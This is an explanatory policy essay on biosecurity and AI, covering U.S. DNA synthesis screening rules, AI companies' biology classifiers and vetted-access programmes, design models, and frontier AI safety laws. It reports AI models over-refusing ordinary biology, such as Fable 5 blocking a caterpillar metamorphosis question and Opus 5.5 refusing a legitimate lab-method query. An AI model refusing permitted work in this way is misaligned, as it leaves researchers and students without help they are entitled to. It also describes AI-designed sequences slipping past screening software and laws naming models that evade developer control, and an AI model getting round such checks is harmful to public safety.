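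In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, but the new version arrived 15 months after his deadline. Meanwhile, suppliers were preparing for a stricter standard, due to take effect on October 13, 2026, that would require them to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even ones that don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained 11 days before that date that the government hadn't issued the guidance it had promised, which left companies without an official method for meeting the standard.

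### What the November policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening replaced the framework on November 5, 2026. Its requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the details.

Suppose a university biologist with a federal grant orders a gene in 2028. She has to use a certified supplier. The supplier must confirm who she is, screen any order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep the records for at least eight years. If the software flags her order, its operator reports the order to the FBI or another federal authority. The supplier makes its own report if it can't resolve the concern.

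A researcher who ignores these rules and buys from an uncertified website can lose her funding immediately and be denied more for up to five years. Her violation can also count against her whole institution. The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchases, although the work will fall on their biosafety officers.

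The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The policy encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to buy back older machines or offer trade-ins.

NIST's role may be the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks, for example by posing as dangerous customers. A supplier's test results will therefore matter more than its promise to screen. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and the White House did not guarantee any for the extra work.

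Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and that synthetic DNA isn't the only way to obtain a dangerous germ.

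### The buyers it leaves out

A drug company spending its own money, a privately funded start-up and a hobbyist can still buy DNA from an uncertified supplier. Under the policy, officials should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI notes that the policy provides no way to make this happen.

Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes they will. Those that sell only to private customers have much less reason to screen. The policy could even leave the least careful suppliers with the least careful buyers, because universities will buy from other suppliers. A future president can also rewrite the policy without Congress's approval.

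Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are backing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Cotton introduced on January 29, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the commerce secretary to require screening of gene synthesis orders and customers. It would also create a testbed at NIST for new biosecurity tools and require the government to review its overlapping powers in this area. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the screening requirement would apply to every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and tests that imitate an attacker.

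The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress begins in January. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them into one bill for the new Congress. The combined bill would have NIST test the software against AI-designed sequences and the Commerce Department review the rules every two years. The White House has already designed a workable system, so Congress would mainly have to decide who must use it.

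California's AB 1864 would impose similar duties within the state, but its status is uncertain. The legislature generally couldn't pass bills after August 31, so if AB 1864 hadn't passed by then, its supporters will have to start again in the new session. Gammack praises California for acting but prefers a national law, because if rules differ between states, customers could easily avoid them by ordering from somewhere else.

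### Why AI companies asked for a law on DNA

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory, although they are competitors and disagree about most AI legislation. The other signatories include Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* describes the idea as popular with both AI's sceptics and its builders.

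The letter also asks for mandatory records of orders, which would help investigators trace a dangerous sale that screening failed to stop. The signatories argue that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace the order to them.

The signatories have their own interests. An AI company gives up very little by supporting a duty on DNA suppliers, and can point to it when legislators propose duties on AI developers. Large DNA companies already pay for screening, so a law would mostly burden competitors that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, among the risks. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but legislators should be more careful about the details, such as whether certification costs so much that new suppliers can't enter the market.

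### Can screening catch designs that nobody has seen before?

Comparing an order with a database of known threats works well for detecting those threats. But AI models can now propose sequences that differ from anything in nature, so a dangerous design might not resemble anything in the database. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current tools may be unable to detect some of these designs.

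The best-known test of gene synthesis screening appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the resulting sequences through the screening software that suppliers use, which failed to flag some of them. The researchers worked entirely on computers and didn't show that any of the designs would be dangerous in reality. Hindustan Times reports that the screening companies had updated their software before the study came out.

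This is fairly encouraging evidence about how the industry responds to a known flaw. It's less reassuring about future flaws, because the researchers told the companies what they had found, which an attacker wouldn't do. A supplier that never updated its software would also remain exposed. The November policy's repeated testing should help with this, if NIST can afford it.

Screening by function could in principle catch a design that looks new but would behave like a known toxin. The software would have to predict what a molecule does from its sequence, which biologists often can't do without making it. If the predictions are too cautious, the company will frustrate many honest researchers by flagging harmless orders. Biological design models weaken screening, but better ones may also improve these predictions.

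### Research that funders won't pay for

Screening checks who is buying DNA. Even trained scientists with good intentions might cause an accident or teach others something dangerous, so research oversight covers whether anyone should do the experiment at all.

In July 2026 the White House issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, replacing a 2024 policy. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some research is too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work and foreign research without proper oversight. He also said that the risks of all biomedical research must be monitored, and that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for how they assess and report those risks.

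The policy relies less on a list than its predecessor did. Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* explains that the policy can apply to work with any biological agent if the work could produce certain high-risk outcomes and serious harm to society. This removes the main weakness of a list, since the policy covers a new germ from the start. But a university committee must predict the results of experiments. Staff who applied the 2024 policy already found its language ambiguous, and a cautious committee may reject useful research because nobody will blame it if a vaccine is never developed as a result.

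The policy is much less strict about work done only on a computer. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers projects that would use a computer design to create or modify an agent in a dangerous way. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including building models that could design new agents, unless the project involves an "entity of concern" such as certain foreign countries.

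For example, a federally funded team could train a biological design model and generate thousands of viral sequences without breaking the prohibition. The team would have to stop if it then planned to make one of those sequences and doing so would meet the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

There is a good case for drawing the line there, because a file can't infect anyone, most designs would probably fail in a laboratory, and the same models help researchers look for medicines. The weakness is that the team could publish its model, and the next person to use it might have no federal grant or biosafety committee and might not ask for permission. If that person needed synthetic DNA, the supplier might be the only one left who could stop them.

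### Is it better to regulate the DNA than the model?

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint, a narrow point that people have to pass through. They work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity projects. Far fewer people order DNA than talk to chatbots, so checking orders inconveniences fewer people than restricting chatbots. A supplier can also check a customer without reading anyone's private conversations or deciding which biology questions are acceptable.

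Screening also reaches people whom an AI law would miss. Australian campaigners wanted their government to block imports from suppliers that don't screen. They cited a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards (EIN Presswire, *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap*, 2026). Many of those tools come from universities and would fall outside laws aimed at frontier developers.

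Screening is also worth having if the sceptics are right and AI matters less than people fear. The laboratory trial with novices left a lot of doubt about how much chatbots help, and legislators who regulate models have to act on that evidence. Harris ordered plague bacteria without AI, and a check on suppliers would have been useful in his case.

Screening gene synthesis orders can't catch everyone. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those could identify dangerous sequences, someone who picked a supplier at random would face a working check 72% of the time. An attacker would look for a supplier with weak checks, so Monrad and colleagues also want it to be hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through. American law can't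 require a company that sells only abroad to screen, though Hopkins expects some foreign suppliers to adopt American standards to keep their American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

AI developers also have information that DNA suppliers lack. Someone might tell a chatbot whom he wants to harm, then send a supplier an order with a plausible explanation. But the supplier has a delivery address, while several of the scientists in Anthropic's misuse report hid their location from the company. If the law let developers and suppliers share information, a warning from one could make the other's evidence much more useful.

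Suppose, again for illustration, that a model's safeguards and DNA screening would each stop 70% of dangerous projects on their own. If the two checks failed independently, together they would stop 91%. The figure would be lower if people who get past one check are also good at getting past the other, which seems likely for trained scientists. Even then, two imperfect checks would usually stop more projects than one.

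Congress therefore has a stronger case for closing the gap in DNA screening than for most new duties on AI developers. The government has already designed a screening system, the industry's leading companies have asked for it, and Congress could extend it to the industry without settling how dangerous chatbots are. There is still a case for regulating the models, because some routes to a weapon don't involve a DNA supplier. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would save lives in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one.

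## When does an AI system's help with biology become help with a weapon?

Anyone who regulates AI models themselves has to decide which answers about biology the models may not give. Nobody has found a clear dividing line, so AI companies combine several rough methods: they measure how much a model could help an attacker, filter conversations by subject, and give vetted scientists more freedom than the public. These safeguards have also blocked many harmless biology requests, including a question about how caterpillars turn into butterflies.

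### Why lists and the purpose test don't carry over

Lists of germs work for laboratories and suppliers because they concern physical things, such as whether a laboratory has plague bacteria in its freezer. The word "plague" in a chatbot conversation is much weaker evidence of danger, since it might come from a history student, a vet or a novelist. A question can also be dangerous without naming any germ, because many laboratory techniques work on both harmless and deadly organisms.

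Inspectors and prosecutors applying the weapons treaties' general purpose criterion can look for signs of intent in buildings, bank accounts and chemical stores. But a chatbot mostly has only what the user types, and a false explanation can look just like a true one.

Peaceful work can also require a dangerous step. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could therefore ask an AI system the same question and need the same answer.

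### Four possible tests

A company could draw the line by topic, by how specific the answer is, by how much the model helps people, or by who is asking.

A topic test is the easiest to automate. Software could block anything about virology or toxicology, but that would also block questions from infectious disease researchers, medical students and worried patients. It would still miss dangerous requests on subjects nobody had thought to include.

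If the test were how specific the help is, a chatbot could explain why flu changes from year to year but not help someone fix a failed experiment. This fits the evidence that beginners can easily find general information but struggle to make it work. The restriction would hardly affect a pupil, but it would constantly get in the way of a professional, who already knows the general principles and wants help with the details. The test would also miss a skilled attacker who can work out the details himself and needs only broad advice.

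Measured uplift comes closest to what legislators care about. In one set of trials, described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the results. But a trial like this assesses a whole model. Nobody can run one for every question, so a company that finds uplift still has to choose which answers to withhold. If it withholds too many, it will block ordinary researchers. A trial will also miss the help that the model gives to experts if all the participants are beginners.

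Under an identity test, the answer to a question depends on who asks it. A virologist at a known hospital would get help that an anonymous account wouldn't. The test would wrongly exclude independent scientists and people at institutions too small or obscure to pass the checks. It would also miss trusted insiders who intend harm. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would presumably have passed.

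The tests fail in different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. A company can use uplift to decide whether a model needs strict safeguards, topic and specificity to decide what to block, and the user's identity to decide who gets an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic both do roughly this.

### The companies' danger levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, classes a model as "High" for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here means anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

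OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases can't add up unnoticed, whereas they could under Reflection's approach. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic also separates known weapons from novel ones. Its lower level covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training with known weapons. The higher level covers AI that could help more capable groups make new weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic adopted stricter protections against the lower-level danger in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under what it then called AI Safety Level 3, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*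 (2025).

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's Mythos 5.1 model still fell short of the next level in September 2026. To assess it, the company questioned the model with experts, ran automated tests, and held an exercise in which biologists with PhDs worked alongside AI specialists to see whether the models could match human specialists. A month earlier, the company had concluded that the related Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". Both findings can be true because a model can be dangerous enough for the lower level without reaching the higher one.

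Both companies' definitions depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and each company judges its own models. "Novel" is also unclear. A small change to a known virus might make little difference or might make it a much worse threat, so someone has to predict the consequences before deciding which level applies.

### How the filters work

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add other safeguards. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. To build one, its staff write rules on what to allow, produce training examples from them, and test whether the classifier can tell allowed requests from prohibited ones. If the classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, the user gets an answer from the less capable Opus 5 instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

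In 2025, Anthropic said its classifiers blocked a "narrow class" of harmful information. They were meant to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A year later, the company released Fable 5 and blocked it from answering almost all biology questions.

Anthropic attributes the change to the model's greater ability. It divides biology questions into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely innocent, and clearly harmless. It blocks the first three, the third as a safety margin. At launch this margin was very wide. Anthropic says it could instead have delayed the release for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, but then everyone would have had to wait, including people with no interest in biology.

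### Why a small error rate blocks so many people

As with DNA screening, even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10 million legitimate biology questions and 10 hostile ones each week. Its filter catches nine of the hostile questions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, or 100,000. Only about one flag in 11,000 is correct.

If an employee needed five minutes to review each flag, the company would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would cut that to about 21, but only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. A flag alone is therefore very poor evidence that someone is planning an attack. If a law required companies to report every flagged user to the police, they would mostly report students and scientists.

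A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate questions would affect biologists much more than other users. If the errors fell at random, someone who asks 50 biology questions a day would have about a 40% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that day. In practice, the errors would cluster around certain subjects. If virologists asked 1% of the legitimate questions, the filter could block all of their questions and still have an overall error rate of 1%.

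Anthropic's defence is that wrongly blocking a harmless question wastes a few minutes, while a dangerous one that gets through could contribute to a catastrophe. This is a good reason to accept many false alarms, but it doesn't show how many. Taken far enough, the argument would justify blocking all biology questions, and the original Fable 5 filter came close to doing that. The company also has to consider how much a blocked answer would have helped an attacker, and what medical research loses when thousands of scientists get worse answers.

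### Biologists' complaints and the companies' replies

NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected user complaints from July 2026, including reports of trouble with questions about caterpillars and about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Derya Unutmaz, a physician, posted a screenshot in which the model seemed to refuse to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. A notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that the excessive blocking became a running joke, but that some users also had sessions stop mid-task.

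*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, reports a more detailed complaint from a researcher. In September 2026 the blogger and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research a method of preparing patients' samples for genetic testing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. Quick gave the two best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. The refusal still cost about half as much as one of the complete answers.

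One question marked by one expert is enough to show that a company can drive a legitimate user to a competitor without keeping the information from anyone, though not which model is best at biology. bede.im also found Claude's filters erratic. In one week an Opus model refused to explain a basic term in genetics but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the filters' interruptions.

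Anthropic replied that it had deliberately started with cautious safeguards and would improve them. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It now expects far fewer interruptions when people ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. OpenAI has also acknowledged, in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

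The 85% figure is good news for patients and pupils, but it means less to professional biologists. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The company doesn't count those blocks as mistakes because they follow the classifier's rules, though a virologist might well count every one. In the announcement, Anthropic also gives no figure for how many harmful requests the new filter misses, saying only that it still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research.

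Experts also disagree about which research is dangerous. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, argued that many, if not all, of the experiments in Anthropic's five cases were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, which cites *Science*. A more accurate classifier wouldn't settle that dispute, because someone must first decide which research counts as dangerous.

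The critics also want to check the evidence behind the restrictions. In cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify its restrictions. The biologist also found apparent errors in one of the company's public biology tests, including a question that seemed to use mouse data for a human organ. The post is openly hostile to Anthropic, and mistakes in a test of scientific skill don't prove that Anthropic's weapons tests are flawed, but the demand for scrutiny is reasonable. Publishing every question could help an attacker, so letting independent biologists examine the tests in confidence would be a sensible compromise.

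### Letting vetted scientists through

Companies can reduce the harm from a broad filter by exempting people they trust. According to Anthropic, it was already doing this in May 2025, and its staff manually checked whether each applicant's organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, while approved life scientists can use Mythos through a programme Anthropic developed with the US government.

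OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows what such a check involves. Applicants must prove who they are, which organisation they belong to and that they may apply on its behalf. Their research must fit the organisation's mission. They must also confirm details of their organisation's controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person who monitors access, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The organisation agrees to cover certain claims against OpenAI if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can end the access at its discretion.

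A large drug company can easily assign someone to all this, but a three-person start-up may struggle, and a scientist between jobs has no organisation to vouch for her. Access also depends on location. OpenAI initially offered GPT‑Rosalind, its specialised biology model, only to approved business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the model opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. But the special plan for academic laboratories, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, is for American universities. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some US organisations.

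Confirming that someone works at an institute doesn't help if the institute itself is the danger. Several scientists in Anthropic's misuse report had institutional backing, and a state weapons programme could have real laboratories and employees and claim to work on public health. OpenAI tries to address this by also requiring GPT‑Rosalind's users to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. That brings back the problem of judging purpose, although a company can review each of a few thousand organisations much more carefully than a filter can check a message.

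Vetted access for scientists is the fairest way to keep strict filters for the public, if approval is quick and applicants can challenge a refusal. Otherwise, two or three companies could decide which scientists can use the best tools.

### Models that design molecules

Filters and vetting both depend on a company that controls access to its model. Many biological design models have no such company, because university researchers often train them and publish them so that other scientists can check and build on the work. Even on a hosted version, a filter has less to interpret, because users may enter a genetic sequence or the shape of a protein instead of a question in words.

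President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI tried to include these models by setting a computing threshold for them that was a thousand times lower than for other models. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe their training, their security and the results of their safety tests, but they didn't need permission to release the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

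The lower number made some sense, because design models are much smaller than chatbots and almost all would have fallen below the general threshold. But computing power is a poor guide to danger. Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter, pointed out in early 2024 that better software lets developers achieve the same result with less computing, so any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. It described a model for designing mRNA, the kind of molecule in some Covid-19 vaccines, that would cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers and would have been far below even the lower threshold. The developer of a much larger model that only predicted crop diseases, however, might have had to report it.

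Ball preferred controls on physical steps. He wanted DNA orders to be screened, and he wanted customer checks at cloud laboratories, where automated equipment runs experiments that scientists submit remotely.

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) agrees that DNA screening should be mandatory but doesn't consider it enough. Once someone publishes a dangerous design, people in places without screening can use it too. The paper proposes testing models for specific capabilities of concern before release. Testers would check whether a model could substantially simplify, speed up or enable work capable of causing a new human pandemic, a similar outbreak in animals or plants, or widespread environmental damage.

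The proposal would apply this test "regardless of human intent", which avoids guessing what users want and covers accidents by well-meaning scientists. Most biology research should be unaffected, since few models could contribute to a pandemic. For those that could, the developer might offer access through a controlled service instead of publishing the model.

The tests are difficult to run. A written exam suits a chatbot but not a model that produces DNA sequences. Making the sequences would be the surest way to find out whether they work, but that could be the experiment the test is supposed to prevent. Testers would often have to rely on safer substitutes and computer predictions, which may overstate or understate the danger.

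Academic developers also have little money for safety testing and strong reasons to publish quickly. When Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2024, no outside organisation had published a biosecurity assessment of a biological design model, although more than 100 people had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate such systems before release. One university team had tried a cheaper precaution, leaving certain viruses out of its model's training data. Other scientists altered the model within weeks of its release, and Pannu and colleagues concluded that the precaution did little to reduce the real risk.

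General-purpose models are also starting to operate these specialist tools. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source software for designing proteins and asked it for molecules that would attach to 12 targets, an early step in developing many medicines. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. The company reported this result itself, and the task was peaceful, but it suggests that a chatbot and a design tool can do more together than separate tests would show. If a university publishes the tool and a company supplies the chatbot, a law that requires each of them to test only its own model could leave nobody responsible for testing the combination.

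## What must the largest AI developers do by law, and why do some rules leave manipulation out?

Laws on AI developers mostly apply to the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, not to university design tools. Such laws are already in force in the EU and California, and those in New York and Illinois apply from January 1, 2027. All four require these companies to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Only the EU also expects them to assess whether it could manipulate the public.

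None of the four requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model. The American laws mainly require the company to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. Several bills in Congress would go further and let the government stop a dangerous model, but none had passed by early December 2026.

### The four laws compared

| Law | Who has the main duties | Harms named | Main duties | Highest penalty | Start |
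|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | In the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
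| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue over $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Nearly identical to California | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
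| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Nearly identical to California | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours and pay for yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' thresholds "materially identical", so a company covered by one of these laws will almost certainly be covered by all three. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would presumably count as posing systemic risk in the EU but not as a frontier model in California.

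The fines differ even more. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million in Europe, while California caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of company size.

### What Europe expects

The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread widely through the products that use them. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it can cover harms that are hard to count.

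The code of practice, which experts finished in July 2025, turns this into a procedure. For each of the four risks, a company works out how its model might cause harm, tests the model and compares the results with risk levels it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It also reports its reasoning to the European Commission, which can demand more information, run its own evaluation of the model and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw it.

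Since each company sets its own levels, two companies could get the same test result and reach different decisions. This is a particular problem for manipulation. A developer can measure how far its model shifts opinions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but nobody has established whether 13 points is acceptable and 20 is too many.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still show the European Commission by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

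### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Most of its duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full.

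Suppose a man with some laboratory training gets help from a frontier model and releases a toxin on a ferry, seriously injuring 60 passengers. Each part of the definition would apply to the risk of such an attack as follows.

A **"foreseeable and material risk"** can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, even if the company hasn't released it. This includes the risk that a thief copies the model from a server. The law doesn't say how likely a harm must be for the risk to be material, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of the ferry attack might or might not qualify.

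A model can **"materially contribute"** without being the only cause. The man chose to attack and did the physical work, but the model would still have contributed materially if he couldn't have made the toxin without it. Using it only to correct the spelling in his notes wouldn't count.

The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

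The harm must come from "a single incident", such as an attack that hurts 60 people on a ferry. If 60 people in different towns each used the model to poison one neighbour, that probably wouldn't qualify.

The incident must involve the model doing one of three things. The first is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

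The ferry attack would come under the first kind, but the law doesn't define "expert-level". A company could point to the bad advice that chatbots gave beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The state could reply that models outscore most virologists on written tests.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. If a chatbot operated a university's protein design tool, the chatbot's developer could therefore still have a catastrophic risk to manage. The university would normally have no duties, because its tool isn't a frontier model.

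The last exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". If the man could have found the same instructions in a library, the model's answer wouldn't count. But the company can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. This standard is stricter than the comparison Reflection made when it tested its Beam model against another company's open-weight model.

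The definition is less exact than its figures of 50 people and $1 billion suggest. They set how large a harm must be, but the developer still has to judge how likely the harm is and how much the model would contribute to it. For biological weapons, the evidence is weakest on those two questions.

### What the states make companies do

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers can't punish safety staff for raising concerns about catastrophic risks.

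Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they recognise dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they use outside assessors. Every three months, they must normally send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The $1 million penalty applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can seek it.

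SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. A company can comply by promising little and keeping its promise, but can be fined if it promises strict testing and falls short. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare companies' promises.

The reporting duty also has a gap, because the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that is good at biology, the company might not have to tell California until somebody was hurt or killed.

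The first version of New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, a narrower standard than California's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the risk definitions in both the amended New York act and the Illinois law as "virtually identical" to California's.

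Illinois adds a check on whether companies follow the rules. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, says developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. An audit could catch a company that skipped the biology tests it had promised, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether those were the right tests.

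Illinois has also prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must name any federal rules on incident reports, risk reduction and audits that are at least as strict as its own. A company can then meet the state's requirements by following those federal rules.

### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed such a federal law, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

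The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, with one change that could matter for biology. Where California refers to "expert-level" help with a weapon, the bill refers to help that "is not publicly available". This avoids arguments about what an expert would know. But a developer might claim that anything a free open-weight model can do is publicly available, even though the bill also has California's exclusion for information from other sources. If courts accepted that claim, one careless release could lower the standard for every later model.

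The bill is stricter about theft. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters would be a reportable incident even if nobody got hurt.

The proposal would classify developers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer would have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer would have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. Counting spending helps cover start-ups that have raised and spent billions but sold little, which could fall below California's revenue threshold for large developers.

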